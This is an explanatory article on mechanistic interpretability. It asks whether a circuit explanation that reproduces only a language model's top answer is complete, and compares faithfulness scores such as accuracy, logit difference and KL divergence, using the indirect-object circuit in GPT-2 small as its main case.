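# Whether a circuit explanation that recovers only a language model's top answer is complete

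## What does a circuit explanation claim, and what does a model output?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by breaking it into parts a person can understand. One of the field's main products is the circuit explanation, a claim that a small subset of a network's components and connections is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers test the claim by switching off everything outside the subset and checking whether the behaviour remains. In a language model, the behaviour is nearly always a prediction of what comes next in a text, which the model makes by assigning a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. A circuit can reproduce the most likely word and still get the probabilities badly wrong.

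### From a prompt to a next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as long sums. Each token of the prompt enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds more vectors to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back.

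Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons make most of the additions to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, so a name early in a sentence can affect the prediction at its end. MLP neurons work at one position at a time. Each responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers, according to *MechRL* (2026).

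After the last layer comes a final layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Every component's contribution therefore goes through a divisor that depends on all the others. (Some neurons, called entropy neurons, affect the model's confidence largely through this divisor.) An unembedding matrix then converts the normalised vector into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with h for the final state of the residual stream, LN for the layer normalisation and W_U for the unembedding matrix:

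p(next token) = softmax(W_U LN(h))

The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For token i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits.

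The resulting list of probabilities is the output distribution, and whoever runs the model picks a token from it. Taking the token with the highest logit, the argmax, gives the same continuation every time and does not use the other probabilities. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token at 10% is drawn about one time in ten.

Systems that sample usually also have a temperature setting, a positive number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so the top answer is the same at any temperature. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and as it rises without limit, the distribution approaches one in which every token is equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) analyse these properties in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* and prove that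 temperature is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the top answer.

A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows how much can move while the answer stays put.

| Case | Mary | the | John | Logit of Mary minus logit of John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 3.5 |
| Same logits, temperature 2 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 1.75 |
| Same logits, temperature 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | 7.0 |
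| Logit of "the" raised to 3.9 | 52% | 47% | 2% | 3.5 |

"Mary" is the top answer in all four rows. In the last row, even the gap between the two names is unchanged, because the extra weight on "the" shrinks both names' probabilities by the same factor.

### Indirect object identification

The tokens in the table come from the standard example in circuit research. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject of the last clause. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

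Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. A gap of 3.5 means the right name is about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, a conversion given in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%. At those odds, the wrong name can't account for much of the remaining probability, so most of it must be on other tokens. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that repeats the subject, the average gap hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%.

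Even "top answer" is ambiguous unless the candidates are specified. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only two names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested the same model on its own version of the task and allowed any continuation from the whole vocabulary. The model's most likely continuation was the right name 92% of the time.

### What it takes to run a circuit

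Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge between two components when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads. They interpret it as a three-step procedure that produces a name but no probability: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

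Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that a subgraph does not run on its own, because components inside the circuit still need inputs from components outside it. Ablation supplies substitute values for the outside components' activity. Zero ablation sets that activity to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may depend on a component's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, a form of what many papers call activation patching, uses the component's activity on one other prompt, typically a near copy of the original with a crucial word changed.

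Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names. These averages don't identify the right name, but they can still carry the information that a name belongs in the gap. Wang and colleagues also ablated only attention heads, so the MLP layers, layer normalisations and embeddings ran as usual. "The circuit alone" therefore means the circuit's 26 heads, these other components, and averages in place of the missing heads. Some of the confidence in the resulting output may well come from parts outside the circuit.

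Whether a circuit passes a test can depend on what replaces the heads outside it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. The score was the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). In Qwen3-4B, replacing every head outside the circuit with averages over natural text lowered the margin from +1.13 to −0.79 on one kind of label, and keeping a random set of heads instead did no worse. When the averages came from closely matched prompts, the circuit's heads clearly beat random ones.

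The substitute prompt also affects what the task is. Mueller and colleagues observe that if it replaces one of the names in an IOI sentence with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which differs from simply producing the right name.

### Two meanings of "complete"

A circuit is complete in its parts if it contains every component the model uses for the task, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by "complete". They give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one can reproduce the behaviour perfectly but has missed half the mechanism. They test completeness under knockouts by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two stay similar. A thorough test would require checking exponentially many combinations of components, so they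 tried a sample.

A circuit can also be complete in its output, meaning that it accounts for the model's whole prediction, including its probabilities. An explanation judged only by the top answer may be incomplete in this sense, regardless of which components it includes. The controversy over such explanations is about this kind of completeness.

The two meanings are connected, because whether a component counts as "used" depends on what the researcher measures when removing it. Suppose a component lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount and has no other effect. Removing it raises the probability of "Mary" but leaves the gap between the two names' logits unchanged. Wang and colleagues scored their knockouts by that gap, so knocking out this component would not have changed their score. A circuit without the component is missing a part if the output is the whole distribution,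 but not if the behaviour is a choice between two names.

Gao and Gao call their final 189-head circuit for Qwen3-4B complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in those layers does not hurt performance. Under resample ablation, the circuit's margin exceeds the intact model's by 0.89 nats on one kind of label and 1.26 on the other. The intact margins were about 0.55 and 1.14, so the typical odds on the right label rise from under 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1 for the first kind, and from about 3 to 1 to 11 to 1 for the second. On balance, the heads outside the circuit reduced the margin, so the circuit can get the label right without them but cannot reproduce the model's odds.

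Completeness has other meanings in the literature. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), it is the share of the model's performance that remains after ablating the circuit, so the ideal value is zero. Gao and Gao also use the word for whether heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same function on new prompts.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is how concentrated the output distribution is on its leading tokens. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Confidence can be measured from one output, but measuring calibration requires many predictions and their correct answers. Changing the temperature can improve or worsen a model's calibration without changing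 any of its top answers. Guo and colleagues found that fitting a single temperature on held-out data was often the most effective way to correct overconfident classifiers.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models tend to be well calibrated on the next token right after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. In the paper's own experiments, instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke calibration over the meaning of whole answers. So the confidence that a circuit has to reproduce will be sensible in some models and quite misplaced in others.

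A circuit explanation describes the model, so the circuit's confidence should match the model's, even where the model's confidence is wrong. If a model assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time, a circuit that assigns them 70% is better calibrated but describes the model less accurately. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to answers. On nearly all its tasks, a circuit scores by agreeing with the intact model, even when the model is mistaken. Shi and colleagues built a version of this principle into a statistical test, in which the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example, so a circuit that regularly outperforms the model fails.

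Whether a circuit explanation describes a model accurately is a separate question from whether the model's probabilities are right. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a probability of 49% on the IOI sentences. That looks far too low for these templates, where the indirect object is always the right continuation by construction. It might be about right for ordinary writing, where "John gave a drink to" could easily continue with "the" or "a". Explaining GPT-2 small doesn't require settling whether 49% is too low. A circuit that put 95% on "Mary" would suit the templates better but describe GPT-2 small less accurately.

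A circuit could give the same top answer as the model on every prompt but assign that answer different probabilities. One view is that the explanation is then incomplete, because the model outputs a probability distribution and the circuit gets that distribution wrong. The opposing view is that an explanation need only cover the behaviour it names, so if that behaviour is the choice of answer, nothing is missing.

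## What does each evaluation score ask a circuit to recover?

An evaluation score is a number that compares a circuit's logits with the full model's on the same prompts. Researchers use many different scores, often calling them all "faithfulness", and each is unaffected by some changes to the logits. A circuit can therefore get a perfect score even when its logits differ from the model's in those ways.

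In a toy example with four tokens, the prompt is an IOI sentence, the correct answer is "Mary", and the wrong name is "John". Each cell gives a logit, followed by the probability in brackets.

| Token | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 (0.64) | 4 (0.86) | 2 (0.35) |
| the | 1 (0.24) | 2 (0.12) | 2.5 (0.58) |
| a | 0 (0.09) | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.05) |
| John | −1 (0.03) | −2 (0.002) | −1 (0.02) |

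Circuit A doubles every logit, so it keeps the model's ranking of answers but gives the top one too high a probability. Circuit B raises only the logit of "the", by enough to make "the" its top answer.

In the formulas, z and p are the model's logits and probabilities, c and q are the circuit's, y is the correct token, and N is the number of prompts.

### Scores that use only the order of the tokens

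Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer is correct:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax c = y]

1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The result depends on which candidates are allowed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour relies on a smaller circuit. It uses restricted-choice accuracy, where the correct token only has to outrank a fixed list of alternatives. Circuit B gives the wrong answer when all four tokens are candidates, but the right one when the only candidates are "Mary" and "John".

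Agreement replaces the correct token with the model's own top answer:

agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax c = argmax z]

An answer-only explanation has to pass only one test: the circuit must give the same answer as the model. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) call this exact match in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. It differs from accuracy when the model is wrong. One of their very sparse circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" matched GPT-2 small's answer on 64% of prompts but was correct on only 55%.

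Neither score changes as long as the top token stays the same, even if its margin over the second token goes from 0.01 to 10 or the other tokens change order.

Top-k agreement looks further down the list. It is the share of the model's k most likely tokens that are also among the circuit's k most likely. It ignores the order within that group, so circuit B gets full marks for k = 2, with "Mary" and "the" merely trading places. Rank correlation does use the order. A common version, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of tokens and computes

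tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Circuit B reverses one of the six pairs, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Bhaskar and colleagues used this score for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. They compared the model's ranking of the endings 00 to 99 with the circuit's.

A circuit can have a perfect rank correlation with the model and still not match its confidence. Applying any increasing function to all the logits, such as dividing them by a temperature, leaves the correlation unchanged. Mechanistic Validity's *D05 — Top-K Accuracy*, a page in an online catalogue of circuit tests, lists as the method's limit that two distributions can have the same ranking but different confidence.

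Order-based scores also change in jumps. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide to these experiments, they can make an important component look irrelevant because removing it doesn't quite change the top answer, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change it. The guide recommends continuous scores for finding a circuit but accepts accuracy for checking a finished one, because whether the model gets the question right is in some sense what the researcher cares about.

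### Scores that compare chosen tokens

The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus that of one named alternative:

logit difference = c(Mary) − c(John)

Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the logit difference, and neither does changing a third token's logit. Circuit B therefore matches the model exactly, with a difference of 3. Circuit A has a difference of 6, so its excess confidence does affect this score.

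The guide to activation patching treats the logit difference's insensitivity to other tokens as an advantage. GPT-2 small needs some mechanism for predicting that a name comes next and another for selecting which name, and the logit difference isolates the second. The metric also suits the architecture because, layer normalisation aside, each component adds a fixed amount to the difference. The guide mainly warns that the score can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. Damage that pushes the model's output towards a uniform distribution can look like an improvement if the wrong answer started with a high probability.

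Some tasks have no single correct token. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies whether models expect a person or a thing after phrases such as "The victim was examined by the". Its score is the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. The score stays the same if logits change within either set but the set's average does not, and a noun the model would never produce counts as much as the most likely one.

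Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that it runs from an ablated model to the full one. Mueller and colleagues define

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it has the model's logit difference. The ratio inherits everything the logit difference ignores. Nothing confines it to the range from 0 to 1, either.

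Probability difference does the same comparison after the softmax, usually between two groups of tokens:

probability difference = P(correct group) − P(incorrect group)

For greater-than, the groups are the years after the cutoff and the years up to and including it. Moving probability within a group doesn't change the score, and Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a circuit could exploit this by always answering 99. They added a stricter version that compares only the ten years on either side of the cutoff.

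Unlike the logit difference, the probability difference depends on every other token's logit, because all the logits enter the softmax's denominator. Raising the logit of "the" in circuit B lowers the probabilities of both names and shrinks the gap between them from 0.61 to 0.34. A component's effect on a probability also depends on the starting point. In the guide's example, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring probability can fail to detect components that work against the correct answer. This can happen, for example, when the probability is already close to zero and can barely fall.

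### Cross-entropy loss

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(y)

For the full model in the example, the loss on "Mary" is −log 0.64, or 0.44. Circuit A's loss is 0.15 and circuit B's is 1.04. Circuit A does better than the model it is supposed to explain, because extra confidence in a correct answer always lowers the loss. (Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations, reports the percentage of the loss that an explanation recovers.)

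The loss on each prompt depends on every logit, but only through the probability of the correct token. It stays the same no matter how the circuit divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

Logit difference and average loss are continuous and respond to confidence, but neither tests the whole output distribution. Suppose a third circuit copies the model but swaps the logits of "the" and "a". Its top answer, logit difference, probability difference and loss all equal the model's, yet it gives "a" a probability of 24% instead of 9%. A real vocabulary allows many more such errors. Qwen2.5, for instance, has 151,936 tokens, and matching one logit difference fixes only one of the 151,935 independent gaps between their logits.

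Averaging weakens the test further, because a circuit that is too confident on half the prompts and not confident enough on the rest can still match the model's average. Shi and colleagues define a faithfulness metric that avoids this by taking the absolute value or square of the gap between the model's score and the circuit's on each prompt before averaging, so that opposite errors don't cancel.

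### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only change to the logits that leaves it at zero is adding the same number to all of them. The swap of "the" and "a", which four other scores did not detect, has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

If the correct token were sampled from the model's own distribution, the circuit's expected loss would exceed the model's by exactly the KL divergence. In the example, the model's expected loss on its own samples is 0.95 and circuit A's is 1.16, so A's KL divergence is 0.21. The ordinary loss doesn't measure this difference because it is computed only on the one token that appears in the data.

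The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Circuit evaluations usually put the model first, which weights each token's error by the model's probability for that token, so errors on tokens the model gives low probability add little to the score. Circuit A scores 0.21 with the model first and 0.14 with the circuit first, while circuit B scores 0.25 and 0.27. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) computes the divergence over only the top 100 logits, which leaves the rest of the vocabulary unchecked.

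A small enough KL divergence guarantees that the circuit gives the model's top answer. On the example prompt, no other token can become as likely as "Mary" until the divergence reaches about 0.10 nats. This threshold depends on how much more likely the model's top token is than the runner-up, and when the two are nearly tied, a tiny divergence can change the top answer. Above the threshold, the answer may or may not change. A and B are both above it, but only B gets the answer wrong.

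Papers nearly always report the mean over prompts, (1/N) Σ KL(p ‖ q). Keeping the worst case, the maximum over prompts, low is much harder. If a circuit has a divergence of 0.01 on 99 prompts and 3 on the hundredth, its mean of 0.04 looks excellent, but its worst case is 3. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that aggregate scores can hide failures on individual inputs, and cite a finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. A mean can't establish that a circuit reproduces the model's distribution on a task, because that claim covers every prompt.

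Common software also gets small KL divergences wrong. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ablated single edges in GPT-2 models and compared PyTorch's KL scores with more precise calculations. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the score was negative or more than 10% off for 19% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 small and 59% in GPT-2 medium. Most of these errors were in scores below about one millionth, so the thousand most important edges stayed the same. But in 16-bit arithmetic, only 38% of the top thousand in GPT-2 medium were correct. Computing the divergence directly from the logits, instead of from rounded probabilities, removed nearly all of these errors.

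### The two circuits under every score

Two of the scores use a fully ablated model as a reference. In the table, this model is assumed to give all four tokens equal logits. *MechRL* uses the normalised KL as its score, which is 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut.

| Score | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
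| Accuracy, Mary or John only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement with the model's top answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Normalised logit difference (f) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability difference, Mary minus John | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.44 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
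| Normalised KL | 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Circuit A is perfect by every score that uses only the order. A researcher who looked only at the logit difference would prefer circuit B, which answers "the". KL divergence penalises both by similar amounts, so it doesn't distinguish B's wrong answer from A's wrong confidence in the right answer.

### Refitting the temperature

A small addition to the KL test can tell these errors apart. Divide all the circuit's logits by a temperature T, choose the T that minimises the mean KL divergence from the model, and see how much divergence remains:

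minimum over T > 0 of (1/N) Σ KL(p ‖ softmax(c/T))

Guo and colleagues' correction for overconfident classifiers works the same way, except that its target is the true labels rather than the model's own probabilities.

Circuit A's only error was the scale of its logits. At T = 2, they become 2, 1, 0 and −1, exactly matching the model's, and the divergence falls from 0.21 to zero. For circuit B, the best temperature is about 1.67, and the divergence falls only from 0.25 to 0.18. "The" remains the top answer at any temperature.

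Divergence can remain after refitting even when the circuit gets the top answer right. The circuit that swaps "the" and "a" is one example, since no temperature repairs it. Another is a circuit that is too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others, which a single temperature can't fix. Fitting a separate temperature to each prompt would hide that error, because some part of the model has to set the confidence for each prompt, and the fitted temperatures would stand in for that part. So the refit is most informative alongside agreement with the model's top answer. When agreement is high, a divergence that vanishes at one temperature means the circuit is missing a single number, while one that persists means its probabilities are wrong in a more complicated way.

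### Why automated discovery adopted KL divergence

The choice of score matters even more when an algorithm uses it to build the circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which starts with the model's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what each carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. If H is the current subgraph and H_new is the same subgraph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

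KL(model ‖ H_new) − KL(model ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold set by the researcher. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

KL divergence was appealing partly because it works for any next-token prediction, while a logit difference requires someone to name the right and wrong answers for each task.

The stronger reason is that KL divergence has a minimum, which it reaches only when the circuit's output distribution matches the model's. An algorithm that maximises the logit difference can overshoot the model's value, because removing components that suppress the right answer raises the score. In one run of an early version that did this on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, while the model's was about 3.55. Conmy and colleagues also tried penalising the distance from the model's logit difference, but this was unstable because whether a component was kept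 depended on whether the subgraph was above or below the model's value when the algorithm tested that component.

Conmy and colleagues tested the choice of KL divergence by checking how well ACDC recovered edges that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than, compared with 0.59 and 0.46 when it used each task's own score. They acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are not a fully reliable reference, and they name a third task, completing Python documentation, as an exception to KL divergence's good results. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed of the scores they tried.

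KL divergence only partly solved the problem of missing components that work against the right answer. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit. ACDC missed these heads when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL it found them only at very small thresholds. The guide to activation patching says KL is useful here because it penalises deviations in both directions, but that it also tracks a lot of variation the researcher may not care about.

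### Performance and resemblance in MIB

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One was to find the components that help a model do a task. The other was to find everything that affects its behaviour on the task, for better or worse. Their benchmark, MIB, gives each goal its own score. If f(k) is the normalised logit difference of a circuit containing a proportion k of the model's edges, then

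CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures performance, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how closely circuits resemble the model, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the area for each score from those points. Both scores therefore evaluate a method for finding circuits rather than a single circuit.

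In the example, which covers a single circuit size, circuit A has f = 2, so it adds twice as much to CPR as a perfect copy of the model would. Its distance |1 − f| is 1, the same as an empty circuit's. Circuit B has f = 1, so its distance is zero, the best possible value for CMD, even though its top answer is wrong.

CMD measures how closely a circuit resembles the model, but only in one logit difference. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of the underlying score is perfect and that the choice helps define the task. A CMD near zero supports the claim that an explanation matches the model's preference between two answers, but the explanation hasn't been tested on the rest of the output distribution.

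The two goals also suit different methods. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep while preserving the model's behaviour. It was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, which Mueller and colleagues found unsurprising because the method doesn't search specifically for components that help.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, adapted CMD to circuits that explain a model's response to a single prompt. Their score is equivalent to

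NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

with f computed from whatever task score the researcher chooses. They introduced it because the plain ratio misbehaves when the model's score hardly differs between the original and corrupted prompts. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the probability of the right option minus the average of the wrong ones was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 on the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The ratio came to 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered the behaviour twice over, and NDF was 0. The cap has a cost, though, because NDF gives zero both to a circuit that recovers nothing and to one like circuit A that has the right answer and twice the logit difference.

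### Scores in recent papers

The field still has no standard score. Logit and probability differences remain common in work from 2025 and 2026, including MIB and the study of animacy. *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the logit difference on the corrupted prompt from the logit difference on the clean one, and calls the result the canonical measure of signal for IOI-style analysis. Wu and Barez use probability difference for multiple-choice questions, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses it for the choice between singular and plural verbs.

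Other papers compare the output distributions of the model and the circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports the KL divergence between them over the full vocabulary. *MechRL* measures faithfulness with its normalised KL on all its tasks and uses logit and probability differences only for ranking edges and for control experiments.

Some researchers still use accuracy. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits with ACDC and compared them mainly by accuracy. They also found that how a circuit is run can matter as much as the score. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections ACDC had selected.

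Several papers report more than one score, which makes it easier to see what a single score misses. Punzo and colleagues report both accuracy and the normalised logit difference, but use the latter to choose circuits. Their circuit for the Qwen 3 4B model reached 97% accuracy while recovering 85% of the logit difference. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses both top-answer agreement and KL divergence to check simplified replacements for four models. *Circuit Condensation* adds KL divergence to its restricted-choice accuracy. The stated reason is that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's output behaviour.

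## What do the scores of the indirect-object circuit test?

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) against three criteria, all based on the gap between the two names' logits. Other researchers have since rerun the circuit with different ablations and scores, so there is unusually good evidence about what we can conclude from that gap. The circuit also contains two heads that lower the logit of the right answer. Whether those heads belong in an explanation depends on whether it must account for the model's confidence.

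### The 26 heads

The circuit's heads fall into seven classes, and the table describes what each class does on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The "S" in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous Token | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
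| Induction | 4 | Use that record to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly do the Name Movers' job once those heads are gone |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

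The Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads correspond, in order, to the three steps of the circuit's procedure. Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular positions in the sentence, so the circuit covers about 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits. Their method, path patching, replaces one head's output along a chosen route with the same head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and records the change in the logit difference. This finds heads that favour one name over the other, but not heads that raise or lower both names' logits equally.

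The method produced strong evidence about how the model chooses between the names. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads carry one signal about the position of the first "John" and another about the name itself. Reversing both signals changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now outscored "Mary" by almost as much as "Mary" had outscored "John" before. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

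### Faithfulness and completeness

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the mean logit difference over IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the distance between the two means, so lower is better:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The model's mean is 3.56. The circuit's is 3.10, which is 0.46 lower and 87% of the model's value. The odds on the right name are about 35 to 1 in the model and about 22 to 1 in the circuit.

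Their second criterion, completeness under knockouts, uses the same F. If K is the set of heads they remove from both the circuit and the model, the score is:

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Of the roughly 67 million possible sets of heads, Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets found by a greedy search. The search started with an empty set and repeatedly added the head, from a random sample, that most increased the difference between the circuit and the model.

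Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. The greedy search found sets with scores up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. One set combined two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why such mixtures mattered. They concluded that the circuit fails the hardest version of their test. This failure is good evidence that the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism for choosing between the names.

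### Heads that lower the model's confidence

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no Negative or Backup Name Movers. It kept the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Previous Token Heads, plus two Induction and two Duplicate Token Heads. Its distance from the model was 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit with twice as many heads. This is probably because its omissions offset each other, since leaving out heads that promote the right name lowers F, while leaving out heads that suppress it raises F.

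The completeness test separated the two circuits under random and class-wise knockouts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because Backup heads compensated. The naive circuit doesn't have these heads, so the random and class-wise knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. Under the greedy search, though, both circuits did about equally badly.

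Faithfulness is an even weaker reason for including the Negative Name Movers. If the aim is a circuit that does the task well, they are a handicap. If the aim is to match the model's logit difference, the circuit does about as well without them. Removing both raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, which is 0.51 above the model's, whereas the published circuit is 0.46 below it. (The table that reports the 4.07 implies a value of 2.62 for the whole circuit, not 3.10, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. With 2.62, removing the Negative heads would bring the circuit closer to the model.)

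The Negative heads are instead included in the circuit because of the third criterion, minimality, which requires every head to make a difference once some set of other heads is removed. Wang and colleagues measured the absolute value of the change in F, so a head could qualify by either raising or lowering the logit difference. They speculate that the Negative heads help the model hedge, avoiding a large loss when it is wrong.

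An explanation of only the top answer doesn't need to include that function. Removing the Negative heads increases the average margin by which the right name beats the wrong one. Conmy and colleagues found that nine of the published 26 heads, none of them Negative, were sufficient to complete the task. When they searched for circuits with a larger logit difference, some small subgraphs had a difference above 15, which corresponds to odds of more than three million to one for the right name over the wrong one.

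Not every model's negative heads suppress the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the corresponding head in the larger GPT-2 medium suppresses the wrong name, which helps with the task.

More recent work suggests that several other heads also counteract the Name Movers. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) shifted the output of two Name Movers in steps, from its normal value to its value on the same sentence with the names exchanged, and measured how the contributions of ten heads in the last two layers changed. For seven of the ten, the contribution to the right name rose proportionally as the Name Movers' signal weakened. One of the Negative heads had the strongest response, seven times the next largest.

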